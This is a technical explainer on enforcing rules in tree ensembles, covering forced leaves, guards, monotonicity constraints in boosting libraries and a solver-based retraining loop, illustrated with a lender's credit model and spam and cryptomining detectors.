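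*Output-Constrained Regression Trees* (Tunç, Özese and colleagues, 2024) proves the same condition for trees that predict several numbers at once. In one of its examples, weekly demand forecasts must add up to the quarterly forecast. If the weekly forecasts from each of two trees add up to 100, their average does too. Averaging can break a minimum order size, which requires a shipment to be either zero or at least some amount. With a minimum of 8, predictions of 0 and 10 are both allowed, but their average of 5 is not.

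The lender can repair its three-class forest by requiring every tree to give referral probability zero in each leaf that applicants with incomes below 10,000 can reach. This is stricter than requiring only that referral not be the most probable class. Outputs with $p_{\text{refer}} = 0$ form a convex set, so the forest's average also gives referral probability zero, and the forest cannot predict referral for these applicants. To grow such trees, the learner puts the income test at the root and grows each side's subtree from that side's examples alone. Step 1 has already removed the referred applicants with low incomes, so no leaf on the low-income side contains a referral. (This assumes that some examples remain on that side and that the software reports plain class fractions without smoothing them away from zero.) The guarantee here depends on that filtering step, unlike in the two-class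 procedure.

Hard voting needs no repair, because a class without votes cannot win while another class has some. In the example, approval and rejection get one vote each and referral gets none, so referral cannot win however the software breaks the tie. If no tree votes for the forbidden class, a hard-voting forest obeys the rule with any number of classes.

Recent papers still define the forest in both ways. *RCProb* (2026), which presents a method for extracting readable rules from ensembles, averages class probabilities. *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (2026) uses the majority vote. A lender cannot apply a proof about majority-vote forests with three possible answers to scikit-learn's forests, because those average class probabilities.

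### Boosted ensembles and the base score

Bride and colleagues develop their method for forests and say it also applies to boosting. They define a boosted ensemble as a weighted sum of class distributions with no constant. The theorem covers this form as long as the weights are not negative, but it does not cover ensembles that add a base score, such as XGBoost's.

Suppose two trees each give a minor −0.1. Judged by its sign, each tree declines. With a base score of +0.3, which corresponds to an approval probability of about 57%, the total is

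$$0.3 - 0.1 - 0.1 = +0.1,$$

and the model approves. *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* defines the prediction of a boosted ensemble as the sign of the summed tree outputs, with no separate constant. By that definition the same two trees give −0.2 and decline. To apply a result proved for that definition to a model with a base score, one can add the base score to every leaf of the first tree, which leaves the total unchanged. The first tree then gives the minor +0.2, and the violation becomes visible.

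For a sum, the simplest way to guarantee that the model declines every minor is to keep the base score and every leaf value a minor can reach at or below zero. The total is then at most zero, and the model approves only above zero. To guarantee approval instead, all these numbers must be at least zero and at least one must be positive. *RCProb* notes that boosted ensembles pass their sums through a logistic or softmax function to get probabilities. Both functions preserve order, so they do not affect the condition.

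The sign condition is stricter than necessary, and a lender with a positive base score cannot meet it. With forced leaves, it can control the total directly. Put the age test at the top of every tree and let $v_t$ be the number in the forced leaf of tree $t$. Every minor then gets exactly the same score,

$$f(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} v_t,$$

and the rule holds if this number is at most zero. With a base score of 0.3 and two trees, a value of −0.15 in each forced leaf is just enough. That choice is fragile, however. Libraries can predict with only the first trees of an ensemble, for instance when accuracy stopped improving after them, and the first tree alone would give a minor +0.15 and an approval. It is safer to put −10 in the forced leaf of the first tree and 0 in the others. Every minor then scores −9.7, a probability of about 0.006%, however many later trees the software uses. The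 margin also absorbs small changes in the base score when the lender retrains the model.

With three or more classes, a boosted ensemble computes a separate sum for each class. To keep referral from winning, the lender can pick one rival, say rejection, and require the base score and every tree to give rejection at least as high a value as referral, with at least one of them giving it a higher value. The rival must be the same in every tree, because if some trees give approval a higher value than referral and others give rejection a higher value, referral can still win, as it did with averaging.

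The conditions for the three ways of combining trees are as follows. Each must hold at every input in the rule's region.

| Combination | Condition on the trees | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hard voting | no tree votes for the forbidden class | a class without votes cannot win |
| Averaging | all outputs lie in one convex set of allowed outputs | an average cannot leave a convex set |
| Summing, to force a decline | the base score and all reachable leaf values are at most zero | such numbers cannot add up to more than zero |

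### The same guarantee from a guard

A guard is an if-then rule that overrides a model's output in a stated region. The lender could leave its forest unchanged and write a short program that declines anyone under 18, approves any adult who qualifies under the promise, and passes everyone else to the forest.

For a two-class forest, this program and Enforcement Learning give the same model. Let $t_1, \dots, t_T$ be the ordinary trees that Enforcement Learning grows underneath its forced leaves. When a minor applies, all $T$ trees return a score of 0, so the forest's average is 0 and it declines the application. When an applicant outside the forced regions applies, each tree returns the score from its own $t_i$, and the forest averages these scores. A guard in front of a forest made of $t_1, \dots, t_T$ gives the same answers with one age test instead of $T$, and it gives the same scores if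 it reports 0 and 1 for the forced cases.

The guard is also more general, because it works in front of a boosted ensemble with any base score, a three-class forest or a neural network without any proof about averages or signs. If the legal age rises to 21, the lender only has to change one line of code.

One advantage of building the rule in is that it stays with the model. A colleague who loads the lender's forest into another program also gets the age test, while a guard protects only the programs that call it. A verification tool that reads the trees will also find the rule there. But the lender can get this benefit without a special training method, by adding the forced leaves to a finished forest. Bride, Dong and colleagues suggested something similar in *Towards Dependable and Explainable Machine Learning Using Automated Reasoning*, a short precursor to the Silas paper. In their approach,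 when a learned model fails a requirement, a solver finds the conflicting conditions, and the user inserts decision nodes that enforce the requirement.

Nanfack and colleagues offer a different reason for putting domain knowledge inside a tree. Doctors and bankers who examine a tree's tests tend to reject the tree if the tests do not match what they know. In their loan example, a bank adviser asks about a person's age before earnings, so a tree that replaces the adviser should test them in that order. This is a good argument for a single tree that somebody will read, but a much weaker one for a forest of several hundred trees.

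### What the ordinary trees learn from

If the guarantee is the same, training can help only by improving the ordinary trees for the applicants who reach them. Enforcement Learning as described may make these trees worse. It drops the minors whom the lender approved but keeps those it declined, then grows $t$ from the remaining data. The declined minors therefore influence the leaves of $t$, although no minor will ever reach them.

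In the lender's files, leaf A originally held 400 applications, 350 from adults and 50 from minors, with an approval rate of 20% in each group. The filter removed the minors' 10 approvals but kept their 40 rejections. This lowered the leaf's score to 70 out of 390, or 18%, although the approval rate for adults is still 20%.

Two percentage points do not change a decision in leaf A, but they can in a leaf near the threshold. Suppose a deeper tree splits off the low-income applicants with a debt ratio below 0.1, who number 60 adults and 12 minors:

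| Training examples in the leaf | Approved | Total | Score | Decision for adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applications | 37 | 72 | 0.51 | approve |
| After Silas's filter | 33 | 68 | 0.49 | decline |
| Adults only | 33 | 60 | 0.55 | approve |

The lender approved 55% of these adults, yet the tree grown from the filtered data declines them all.

The tree can avoid this by cutting on age itself, since separating the declined minors improves its fit. This cut repeats the test at the top, which matters if the lender limits the depth, and it creates a leaf that no applicant can reach. In a random forest, age may not be among the features available at the node where the cut is needed.

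A simple change is to drop every example from the forced regions, whatever its label, and grow $t$ from the applicants who can reach it. This seems clearly right for the rule about minors, because the remaining minors' rejections reflect the law and not their finances. It is less clear for a rule that tracks risk. If the lender must decline everyone with a debt ratio above 0.9, the rejections above that line may help a tree with few examples learn that applicants at 0.85 are also a poor risk. The lender can train with and without these examples and compare the two versions on held-out applicants outside the forced region. A lender that enforces the rule with a guard has the same choice. If the files contain no examples from the forced regions, the two versions are identical, and Enforcement Learning amounts to ordinary training plus a guard.

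### Evidence on accuracy

The 2019 Silas paper does not report the accuracy of its rule-abiding forests. It compares Silas with two other random-forest programs on four public datasets, but only for ordinary forests trained without a specification. It illustrates Enforcement Learning with a hypothetical case, the recalled car model, in which a user whose forest fails the check trains a new one that is certain to pass. In the abstract of the 2021 journal version, Bride and colleagues list correct-by-construction training among three applications that illustrate the "potential capabilities" of combining machine learning with logic.

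In a related experiment, Tunç and colleagues measured whether it helps to apply constraints while a tree grows instead of correcting the tree afterwards. Their constraints apply to several predicted numbers at every input. The first method finds the best allowed predictions for both sides of every candidate cut and uses them to judge the cut. The second grows a normal tree and then replaces each leaf's prediction with the best allowed one. Both guarantee that the final predictions satisfy the constraints.

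They compared repaired forests with forests that had built-in constraints, using 18 synthetic datasets of 500 to 2,000 examples and 20 trees per forest. Relative to an ordinary tree that ignored the constraints, the mean squared error was 57.75% higher for the repaired forests and 55.10% higher for the forests with built-in constraints. Building the constraints in lowered the error by slightly less than 2% compared with repair. Most of the increase over the ordinary tree came from satisfying the constraints at all, whichever method was used. Building them in also made training slower. On a set of demand forecasts without noise, a single tree of depth 5 took 71 seconds to train with built-in constraints and about one second with repair.

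The difference was larger when the goal was not ordinary prediction error. In one test, the predictions fed into a planning problem, and the measure was regret, the value lost by planning with predictions instead of the true numbers. At depth 5, repair lowered regret by 13% compared with the ordinary tree, and building in both the constraints and the planning goal lowered it by 26%. This is probably because the ordinary tree's cuts were chosen for a different goal, and repairing the leaves cannot move them.

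These results probably overstate what training could add for the lender's rule about minors. The constraints in the experiments still allow many predictions, so better cuts lead to better predictions. The age rule allows only one answer for every minor, so no cuts among minors can improve on it. The rule against referring low-income applicants is closer to the experiments, because the model still has to choose between approval and rejection. A guard would take a forest trained on all three answers and, where referral ranked first, switch to the answer ranked second. A subtree grown only from low-income applicants whom the lender approved or declined can place its cuts where they best separate those two groups, so building the rule in might improve accuracy for low-income applicants.

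## Enforcing monotonicity while the trees grow

Forced leaves cannot enforce the lender's second rule, because monotonicity in income does not determine what any single leaf should output. Boosting libraries enforce monotonicity while they grow the trees, and the user only has to state a direction for each feature. In XGBoost, the setting (0, 1, −1) for age, income and debt ratio leaves age unconstrained, prevents the score from falling as income rises, and prevents it from rising as the debt ratio rises.

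### A check on each split and a bound for everything below it

A boosting library calculates a leaf's value from two sums over the training examples in the leaf. $G$ adds up the gradients, which measure how far and in which direction the current predictions are off, and $H$ adds up the second derivatives of the loss. With a penalty $\lambda$ on large values, the best value is

$$w = -\frac{G}{H + \lambda}.$$

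The code in Debian's copy of *split_evaluator.h*, from XGBoost 3.0.4, enforces monotone constraints on SYCL devices, such as graphics chips, in three steps.

1. For each candidate split, calculate the values of the two children and clip them to the bounds that the node has inherited.
2. If the split is on a constrained feature and the two values are in the wrong order, set its gain to minus infinity, so that the search never chooses it.
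3. After a split on a constrained feature, take the midpoint of the two values. It becomes the upper bound for everything that grows below the child with the lower value and the lower bound for everything below the other child.

A split on an unconstrained feature passes the inherited bounds on unchanged.

Suppose the first cut, at an income of 30,000, gives the two sides values of −0.2 and 0.4. The order is right, and the midpoint of 0.1 becomes the bound. The learner then cuts the low-income side on age and the high-income side on debt ratio:

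| Leaf | Best value | Value with the bound |
|---|---|---|
| income ≤ 30,000, age > 40 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| income ≤ 30,000, age ≤ 40 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| income > 30,000, debt ratio ≤ 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| income > 30,000, debt ratio > 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

Without the bound, the score of a 50-year-old with a debt ratio of 0.5 would drop from 0.3 to 0.05 when their income rose from 28,000 to 32,000. With the bound, the score is 0.1 at both incomes. Each of the three splits passes the order check even without the bound. The income split gives −0.2 to the lower incomes and 0.4 to the higher ones, the age split has no required order, and the debt split gives the higher value to applicants with less debt. The violation appears only between leaves on opposite sides of the first split. Comments in the test file of scikit-learn, whose histogram-based boosting uses the same midpoint, cite this kind of violation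 to explain why ordering each pair of siblings is not enough.

The bounds also affect which cuts the search prefers. In XGBoost's code, a leaf with value $w$ contributes

$$-\left(2Gw + (H+\lambda)w^2\right)$$

to the gain. If $G = -30$ and $H + \lambda = 100$, the best value is 0.3 and contributes 9. At 0.1, the same leaf contributes only 5, so another cut may now win.

### Why the trees and their sum obey the rule

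Take two applicants $x$ and $x'$ who differ only in income, with $x'$ earning more, and follow both down one tree. If they reach the same leaf, they get the same value. Otherwise they part at some node. That node must test income, because they agree on everything else, and $x$ goes to the lower-income side. Let $m$ be the midpoint at that node. Every leaf below the lower-income child has a value of at most $m$, and every leaf below the other child has a value of at least $m$, so

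$$h(x) \le m \le h(x').$$

This relies on later splits never loosening a bound. They can't because both children's values lie within the inherited bounds, and so does their midpoint. For a feature with a decreasing constraint, the inequalities reverse.

The step from one tree to the ensemble is short. Let $h_1, \dots, h_T$ be trees whose values never fall as income rises, and let $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_T$ be weights of at least zero. Then $h_t(x) \le h_t(x')$ for every $t$. Multiplying by $\alpha_t$ keeps the inequality, and adding up gives

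$$\beta_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t h_t(x) \;\le\; \beta_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t h_t(x').$$

Kumar proves that a plain sum of monotone trees is monotone, and *DISSOLVR* (Ramani, Arora and colleagues, 2026) proves the same for sums with non-negative weights. The base score is added to both predictions being compared, so it cannot break a monotonicity rule, although it can break a region rule. The result also holds if the software predicts with only some of the trees. Converting the sum to a probability or comparing it with a threshold preserves the order. A forest of monotone trees is therefore monotone under soft voting. It is also monotone under hard voting, because any tree that outputs approval for $x$ also does so for $x'$.

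A sum of trees can be monotone even if some of the trees are not. If one tree drops by 0.1 at an income of 40,000 and another rises by 0.3 at the same threshold, their sum rises by 0.2 there and is still monotone. A learner that requires every tree to be monotone can't use such a pair, even when the first tree's drop would correct an error elsewhere. But the requirement makes a finished model easy to check. Kumar verified 100 trees one by one in 0.6 seconds, while verifying their sum directly took 480 seconds.

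### How much room the bounds leave

The midpoint is safe but often stricter than necessary. If the high-income side of the lender's tree had stayed a single leaf at 0.4, the older low-income applicants could have kept their 0.3 without breaking the rule, but the midpoint would still have capped them at 0.1.

LightGBM, another widely used boosting library, offers three methods. The default, "basic", uses the midpoint and, according to LightGBM's documentation, over-constrains the predictions. *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees* (Auguste, Smirnov and Malory, 2020) introduced the "intermediate" and "advanced" methods under the names "fast" and "slow".

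The intermediate method bounds each side by the other side's actual values instead of the midpoint. In the lender's tree, the low-income side starts with an upper bound of 0.4, so the older applicants get 0.3. The learner then goes up the tree from the new leaves and down the opposite branch to update the bounds there. The high-income side now has a lower bound of 0.3, so its high-debt leaf gets 0.3 instead of 0.05. If the learner had cut the high-income side first, the high-debt leaf would have kept 0.05, and the older low-income applicants would have been limited to 0.05 too. The result therefore depends on the order of the cuts, unlike with the midpoint method.

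The advanced method keeps separate bounds for different parts of a leaf. An example from Auguste and colleagues, adapted to the lender's features, shows the difference. A first cut on income gives 0.3 to low-income applicants and 0.6 to high-income applicants. A second cut divides the high-income side into 0.5 for applicants with high debt and 0.8 for those with low debt. Without a constraint, the learner would next give 0.7 to low-income applicants with low debt.

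| Method | Upper bound for these applicants | Value they get |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.45, the midpoint of 0.3 and 0.6 | 0.45 |
| Intermediate | 0.5, the lowest value on the high-income side | 0.5 |
| Advanced | 0.8, the value for high-income applicants with low debt | 0.7 |

Only the advanced method compares these applicants with others who have the same debt ratio, as the rule does. It has to store and update many more bounds, and Auguste and colleagues found that it could take up to twice as long as the method LightGBM then used.

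They also addressed a weakness of the greedy search. When the program evaluates a cut on income near the top of a tree, it doesn't count what the resulting bounds will cost further down. Their remedy multiplies the gain of every split on a constrained feature by a factor that depends on the depth $d$, with the root at depth 0. For a setting $\gamma$ above 1, the factor is

$$p = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } d + 1 \le \gamma, \\ 1 - 2^{\gamma - 1 - d} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

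With $\gamma = 2$, the learner makes no such split on the first two levels if another is available. It halves the gain from such a split on the third level and reduces it by a quarter on the fourth. Auguste and colleagues tested their methods on the Adult dataset, census records of 48,842 people. Compared with LightGBM's method at the time, their best combination lowered the loss by up to 1% early in training, but by only about 0.1% once the loss had reached its lowest value. The choice of method therefore seems to matter most for models with few trees.

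XGBoost's histogram method can lose accuracy in a different way. It considers only a limited set of thresholds, and the constraints may eliminate all of them at a node, so the tree stops growing there. XGBoost's *Monotonic Constraints*, the library's guide to the feature, suggests raising the number of bins so that more thresholds remain.

CatBoost, a third library, grows symmetric trees by default, in which all nodes on a level use the same test. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025), a study of how much the constraints reduce accuracy on credit data, reports that CatBoost therefore adjusts the leaf values in every boosting round, whereas XGBoost and LightGBM mainly restrict splits and bound leaf values. Symmetric trees make this adjustment simple. In a tree of depth 3 with one test on income, the eight leaves form four pairs that differ only in the answer to that test. If a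 pair is in the wrong order, setting both leaves to their average corrects it. Ramani and colleagues, whose model predicts how much of a substance dissolves in a solvent, calculate that adjusting the leaves takes negligible computation compared with searching for splits.

### Missing values, categories and several classes

The proof applies only to pairs of applicants who both state an income, because a missing income is neither higher nor lower than a stated one. XGBoost learns at each split which branch missing values should take, and the branch can differ between splits. An applicant who leaves the income field blank may therefore score higher than one who enters 20,000. This doesn't violate the rule as written, but it gives people with low incomes a reason to leave the field blank.

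By default, CatBoost treats a missing value as lower than every other value of the feature, according to CatBoost's *Common parameters*. With an increasing constraint on income, an applicant can therefore never raise their score by leaving income blank. The debt ratio has a decreasing constraint, so leaving it blank guarantees a score at least as high as stating any ratio. The lender should set CatBoost to treat missing debt ratios as the maximum, which the library allows for each feature separately.

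Categories have no order unless the user supplies one. LightGBM and CatBoost restrict constraints to numerical features, so a lender who wants the score to rise with level of education has to code the levels as numbers. Problems can also arise when a model constrains some features and treats others as categorical. yuanx749 fixed one such bug in scikit-learn, in *FIX HistGradientBoosting raising ValueError with monotonic_cst and categorical_feature*. The bug stopped training with an error, so it couldn't produce a model that silently broke the rule.

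With three or more classes, it is unclear what a constraint means. scikit-learn does not allow constraints on such a model. XGBoost has supported them since version 3.4.0 (August 2026) for vector leaves, which hold one number for each class. With vector leaves, a problem with 32 classes needs one tree per boosting round instead of 32 (XGBoost, 2026). *3.4.1 Patch Release (Aug 14, 2026)* (XGBoost, 2026) still classifies them as experimental. If a split puts one class's values in the wrong order, XGBoost keeps the split and gives both children the same value for that class.

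However, the same direction applies to every class, which does not make the probabilities monotone. Suppose the lender's scores for approval, referral and rejection are all 0, so each has a probability of 33%. A higher income raises the approval and referral scores by 0.2 and the rejection score by 1. All three scores have risen with income as required, but the probability of approval has fallen to 24%. To guarantee that the probability of approval never falls as income rises, the lender would need an increasing constraint on the approval score and decreasing constraints on the other two. A simpler solution is to train a separate two-class model for approval against everything else.

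According to its documentation, LightGBM does not fully enforce the constraints if the user asks for leaves that contain a linear formula instead of a constant. The library applies the constraints when it chooses splits but not when it fits the formulas, so a leaf's formula can make the score fall as income rises. Changing leaf values after training carries a similar risk. When a user refits a LightGBM model to new data, each leaf by default gets 90% of its old value plus 10% of a new one, and the documented update formula contains no bounds. A lender that refits its model should check again that it obeys the rule.

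Reports of violations in ordinary use are harder to assess. A user's post on the XGBoost forum, *Monotonic constraint does not work on gbtree*, describes non-monotone predictions from a model with constraints on six of its ten features, but the report is unconfirmed. The guide to *monotone_constraints* in H2O, a machine-learning platform with its own boosting program, describes a built-in consistency check. The check is off by default and tests only whether a node's prediction lies between those of its children, which does not establish monotonicity.

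### Features that change together

A constraint on income applies only if all other features stay the same, but in practice features often change together. When an applicant gets a raise and their repayments stay the same, their debt ratio falls. The constraints on income and debt ratio ensure that neither change can lower the score. But if the lender adds the ratio of the requested loan to income as an unconstrained feature, the raise changes that ratio too, and the score may fall.

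The solubility model of Ramani and colleagues has this gap. They assume that substances dissolve better at higher temperatures, so they constrain three features: the temperature $T$, its inverse $1/T$, and the ratio of $T$ to the substance's predicted melting point. Warming changes all three together, each in the direction that cannot lower the prediction. For mixtures with different solvents, however, the model also receives 24 interaction features that the researchers multiply by $1/T$ and do not constrain. Warming changes these too, so the constraints don't guarantee that the predicted solubility rises with temperature.

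### From a direction to a level

Monotonicity restricts which way a score can move when a feature changes, but not how high or low the score is. A model that gives everyone a score of +1 obeys every monotonicity rule, yet it approves every minor. In a less artificial case, Kumar found that an earthquake model with monotonicity constraints on all four features still predicted spreading where a region rule forbade it.

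A monotone model does make region rules easy to check, though. Suppose the score has a direction for every feature, and let the region be a box in which feature $i$ runs from $l_i$ to $u_i$. Choose the corner $c$ with the most favourable value of each feature:

$$c_i = \begin{cases} u_i & \text{if the score may not fall as feature } i \text{ rises}, \\ l_i & \text{if the score may not rise as feature } i \text{ rises.} \end{cases}$$

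Changing the features of any applicant $x$ in the box to those of $c$, one at a time, never lowers the score, so $f(x) \le f(c)$. The model therefore declines everyone in the box exactly when it declines $c$. A single prediction, at $c$, either proves the rule or gives a counterexample, without a solver. For a rule that requires approval, the lender tests the least favourable corner instead.

Suppose the lender also requires that the score never fall with age. If the lender records age in whole years and its application form accepts incomes up to 10 million, the corner for the rule about minors is a 17-year-old with an income of 10 million and no debt. If the model declines this applicant, it also declines every other minor.

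If the lender doesn't want to impose a direction on age, it has to test the best income and debt ratio once for every interval between age thresholds below 18. Trees trained on the lender's files have no age threshold below 19.5, so one prediction is still enough. The model will probably fail the test, because it scores minors as if they were 19.

Evaluating the model at the corner also gives the size of the worst violation, which a solver's counterexample may not. The earthquake model's violation may be much larger at the corner than at the solver's counterexample, where the log-odds were only 0.012. Kumar calls the violation thin because of that small value, but the counterexample site had a slope of 2.5% and shaking of 0.46 g, in a domain that extends to 10.5% and 0.57 g. Increasing either feature can never lower the score, so the violation at the corner is at least as large.

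### Adding a region rule without losing monotonicity

If the corner fails, the lender can cap the score inside the region $R$:

$$f_{\text{cap}}(x) = \begin{cases} \min(f(x), -1) & \text{if } x \in R, \\ f(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The model now declines everyone in $R$. It also stays monotone if $R$ is closed towards lower scores, which means that changing a constrained feature in its unfavourable direction never takes an applicant out of $R$. To see why, let $x'$ differ from $x$ in one constrained feature and have the more favourable value, so that $f(x) \le f(x')$. If both applicants are in $R$ or both are outside, the cap preserves their order. If only $x$ is in $R$, then

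$$f_{\text{cap}}(x) \le f(x) \le f(x') = f_{\text{cap}}(x').$$

The remaining case, with only $x'$ in $R$, cannot occur, because a closed region that contains $x'$ also contains $x$.

The region of applicants under 18 passes this test because changing income or debt ratio does not change anyone's age, and it still passes if a constraint favours older applicants. The region of debt ratios above 0.9 also passes. In Kumar's earthquake model the score measures risk, so the region has to be closed towards lower risk, and the region of distant sites with weak shaking meets that condition. A rule fails the test if it has the model decline everyone with an income above 500,000 and sends them to a private banker. If the model approves someone at 490,000, that person loses the loan after a raise to 510,000, and no cap can prevent this.

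Forced approvals work the same way in reverse. The lender can raise scores to at least +1 in a region that is closed towards higher scores. Its promise to adults with incomes above 100,000 and debt ratios below 0.2 covers such a region.

Overwriting the score with a constant is riskier than capping it. Suppose the lender sets the score to −1 for every debt ratio above 0.9. An applicant with a ratio of 0.85 and a poor record scores −2. If their ratio rises to 0.95, their score rises to −1, which breaks the rule that more debt must not raise the score. Both scores lead to a rejection, so the error stays hidden until the lender uses the scores to rank applicants or set interest rates. A cap would have left this applicant at −2 or below. A constant is safe in a closed region if it is no higher than any score the model can give, as with a guard that outputs an approval probability of 0.

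The cap needs a line of code outside the ensemble. LightGBM can force chosen splits at the top of every tree, but this does not guarantee the rule, because LightGBM ignores a forced split that makes the gain worse and the setting does not fix the values in the leaves.

The lender can instead add one more tree to the finished model, with a value of $-M$ inside $R$ and 0 outside. If $R$ is closed towards lower scores, this tree is monotone, so the sum stays monotone. The rule holds if $M$ is at least the highest score in the region, which is the score at the corner. If the highest score for a minor is 2.3, then $M = 3$ lowers every minor's score to −0.7 or below.

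## Training against a checker that finds violations

Suppose the lender wants the high-confidence rule, under which an applicant whom the model declines with at least 98% confidence cannot get the loan by restating income and debt ratio. Forced leaves can't enforce this rule, because the rule doesn't fix the model's answer for any region in advance. Checking each split can't enforce it either, because a restated figure may go up or down, and the rule depends on how much the sum of all the trees' outputs changes.

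Chen and colleagues train models to obey such rules with two alternating programs. A booster adds a tree chosen only for accuracy. A fixer then searches the enlarged model for a counterexample and retrains the model under a constraint that removes it. The fixer repeats this until it finds no more counterexamples, and then the booster adds the next tree. The fixer's loop comes from program synthesis, where researchers had used it since 2006 to generate small programs that meet a specification.

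### Trees as lists of clauses

Before retraining, the method rewrites each tree as a list of clauses, one for each leaf. A clause has the form

$$(\alpha_1 x_{j_1} < \beta_1) \land \dots \land (\alpha_m x_{j_m} < \beta_m) \;\to\; R.$$

The clause adds $R$ to the score if an input meets all the conditions, and adds nothing otherwise. Training can change every $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $R$. Chen and colleagues call such a model a logic ensemble.

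The clauses start out as a tree but may not remain one after training. Two leaves on either side of a cut at an income of 30,000 become two clauses, each with its own copy of the threshold. If training moves one copy to 31,000, an applicant with an income of 30,500 may satisfy both clauses, so that both values are added to the prediction. The result is still a tree ensemble in a broad sense, since each clause can be written as a small tree with $R$ in one leaf and 0 in the others.

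### One round on a two-feature detector

Chen and colleagues illustrate the loop with a small version of their cryptocurrency-mining detector. Its two features are whether a site uses WebAssembly (a format for running fast code in a browser) and how many web workers the site starts. Mining sites tend to use WebAssembly and many workers. The rule is that more workers may never lower the suspicion score. One of the starting clauses adds −1.99 to the score of sites with no WebAssembly and at most one worker. Each round of the loop has four steps.

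1. The solver searches for a violation. It finds two sites that both use WebAssembly, one with a single worker and the other with three, where the first has the higher score.
2. The program looks up which clauses each site satisfies. Here each satisfies one, with values $R_1$ and $R_2$, so the rule requires $R_1 \le R_2$.
3. The trainer makes one pass over the training data, improving accuracy while keeping $R_1 \le R_2$.
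4. The solver searches again. In this example it proves that no violation remains, and the round ends.

A score depends only on which clauses an input satisfies, so the constraint in step 2 also covers every other pair of websites that satisfy the same clauses as these two.

Step 3 uses gradient descent, which needs a slope to follow, but a condition such as "workers < 1.5" jumps from true to false. During training, the method therefore replaces each condition with a steep S-shaped curve and each "and" with a product. It moves the numbers in the direction that reduces the error, then shifts them to the nearest point that satisfies all constraints. For example, if a gradient step left $R_1 = 0.9$ and $R_2 = 0.4$, the nearest allowed values would be 0.65 for both. Afterwards, the method restores the sharp conditions, so the solver always checks the model that will make the predictions.

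One round of retraining is often not enough. In a second example, the rule is that changing the share of an account's tweets that contain links may change its spam score by at most 1. The solver finds an account with 2,000 followers whose score changes by 1.31 when that share drops from 0.9 to 0.223. After one round of retraining, the model still breaks the rule on other inputs, so the loop continues. The trainer has to satisfy each new constraint along with all the earlier ones.

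### How the solver searches

The search covers every possible input using only variables that are 0 or 1. The variable $p_i$ is 1 if the input meets condition $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $l_k$ does the same for clause $k$. The score is $\sum_k l_k R_k$. Further constraints exclude impossible combinations. For example, if the model contains the conditions "income < 30,000" and "income < 50,000", the first cannot be true while the second is false, so $p_1 \le p_2$.

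A two-input rule needs a second copy of the variables, $p'$ and $l'$, for the second input. The program forces the two copies to agree on every feature that the rule holds fixed, and then adds the violation itself as a requirement. For a score that may not fall, this is

$$\sum_k l_k R_k > \sum_k l'_k R_k.$$

An integer-programming solver checks whether all these conditions can hold at once. Any solution is a counterexample. If no solution exists, the rule holds for every pair of inputs.

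This program does not include the training examples, so its size depends on the number of clauses, not the amount of data.

### Which rules fit, and what the final check proves

The method accepts only rules that limit the scores to a convex set, because the retraining step uses quadratic programming. For fixed inputs and thresholds, each score is a sum of clause values, so a limit such as "these two scores differ by at most 8" becomes two linear inequalities in those values. The values that satisfy all the accumulated inequalities form a convex set, and quadratic programming finds the nearest point in it. A rule that two inputs must get the same class would leave two separate regions for each counterexample, one for each class, and retraining would require a choice between them.

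The guarantee comes from the last search, because the loop ends only when the solver has proved that the current model obeys every rule. The constraints alone do not guarantee this. The program writes each one for the current thresholds, but retraining can move those thresholds, and the two sites in the counterexample may then satisfy different clauses, which the old inequality does not cover. A poor trainer could make the process slow or the model inaccurate, but if the solver is sound, the final model will still obey every rule.

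If the constraints on the list contradict each other, the program returns "Failure" and no model. Any model it does return is correct. Chen and colleagues' five rules cannot cause this failure, because setting every clause value to zero gives all inputs the same score, which satisfies monotonicity and every limit on differences. The remaining risks with these rules are that the model is useless or that the solver never finishes.

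The program can fail when a rule fixes the level of a score. Suppose the lender trains for its rule about minors and its promise to approve adults with incomes above 100,000 and debt ratios below 0.2. Its trees contain no age threshold below 19.5, so a 17-year-old and a 19-year-old, each with an income of 120,000 and a debt ratio of 0.1, satisfy the same clauses. The rule about minors requires the sum of those clause values to be at most zero, and the promise to adults requires it to be above zero. Unless retraining has moved a threshold between the two ages, the program fails, even though the rules don't conflict and forced leaves would satisfy both. The lender should therefore use forced leaves for its region rules and keep the loop for rules that nothing simpler can enforce.

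### Results on three security datasets

Chen and colleagues trained 15 models with this method, on 4,000 websites, 40,000 Twitter accounts and 422,672 posted links. They compared these models with ordinary XGBoost and with XGBoost under monotonicity constraints. Each cell below gives the percentage of malicious cases the model caught, followed by the percentage of harmless cases it wrongly flagged.

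| Model | Mining websites | Spam accounts | Spam links |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, no rules | 100 / 0.3 | 87.0 / 2.3 | 99.0 / 1.5 |
| XGBoost, monotone | 99.8 / 0.3 | 86.7 / 2.7 | 99.4 / 1.7 |
| Booster-fixer: monotonicity | 100 / 0.3 | 83.2 / 3.2 | 96.3 / 3.5 |
| Booster-fixer: stability | 100 / 0.3 | 86.0 / 2.1 | 92.9 / 3.3 |
| Booster-fixer: high confidence | 100 / 0.3 | 86.1 / 2.6 | 97.6 / 5.4 |
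| Booster-fixer: redundancy | – | 85.5 / 3.2 | – |
| Booster-fixer: small neighbourhood | 100 / 0.3 | 83.9 / 2.5 | 97.1 / 2.8 |
| Booster-fixer: all rules together | 100 / 3.2 | 81.6 / 2.4 | – |

The ordinary XGBoost models broke every rule on both Twitter datasets. On spam accounts, obeying all five rules together lowered the detection rate by 5.4 percentage points and raised the false alarm rate by 0.1 points. The test set held roughly 2,000 accounts of each kind, so the model missed about 110 more spammers and wrongly flagged about two more ordinary users.

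Part of that loss may come from the model's smaller size. The combined model has six trees, while the XGBoost baseline has ten, and Chen and colleagues do not report a baseline with six. They also restricted the features available to every tree except the last. The first tree could use only features that no rule mentions, the second and third could not use low-cost features, and the fourth and fifth could not use monotone features. The first three trees therefore could not break the rules about low-cost features, and the first, fourth and fifth could not break monotonicity, so the solver had less to check.

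In detecting websites that mine cryptocurrency, classifiers trained to obey any one rule performed no worse than XGBoost, but enforcing all four rules together raised the false alarm rate from 0.3% to 3.2%. On 100,000 harmless websites, that would mean 3,200 false alarms instead of 300. Since most websites do not mine cryptocurrency, false alarms could easily outnumber real detections.

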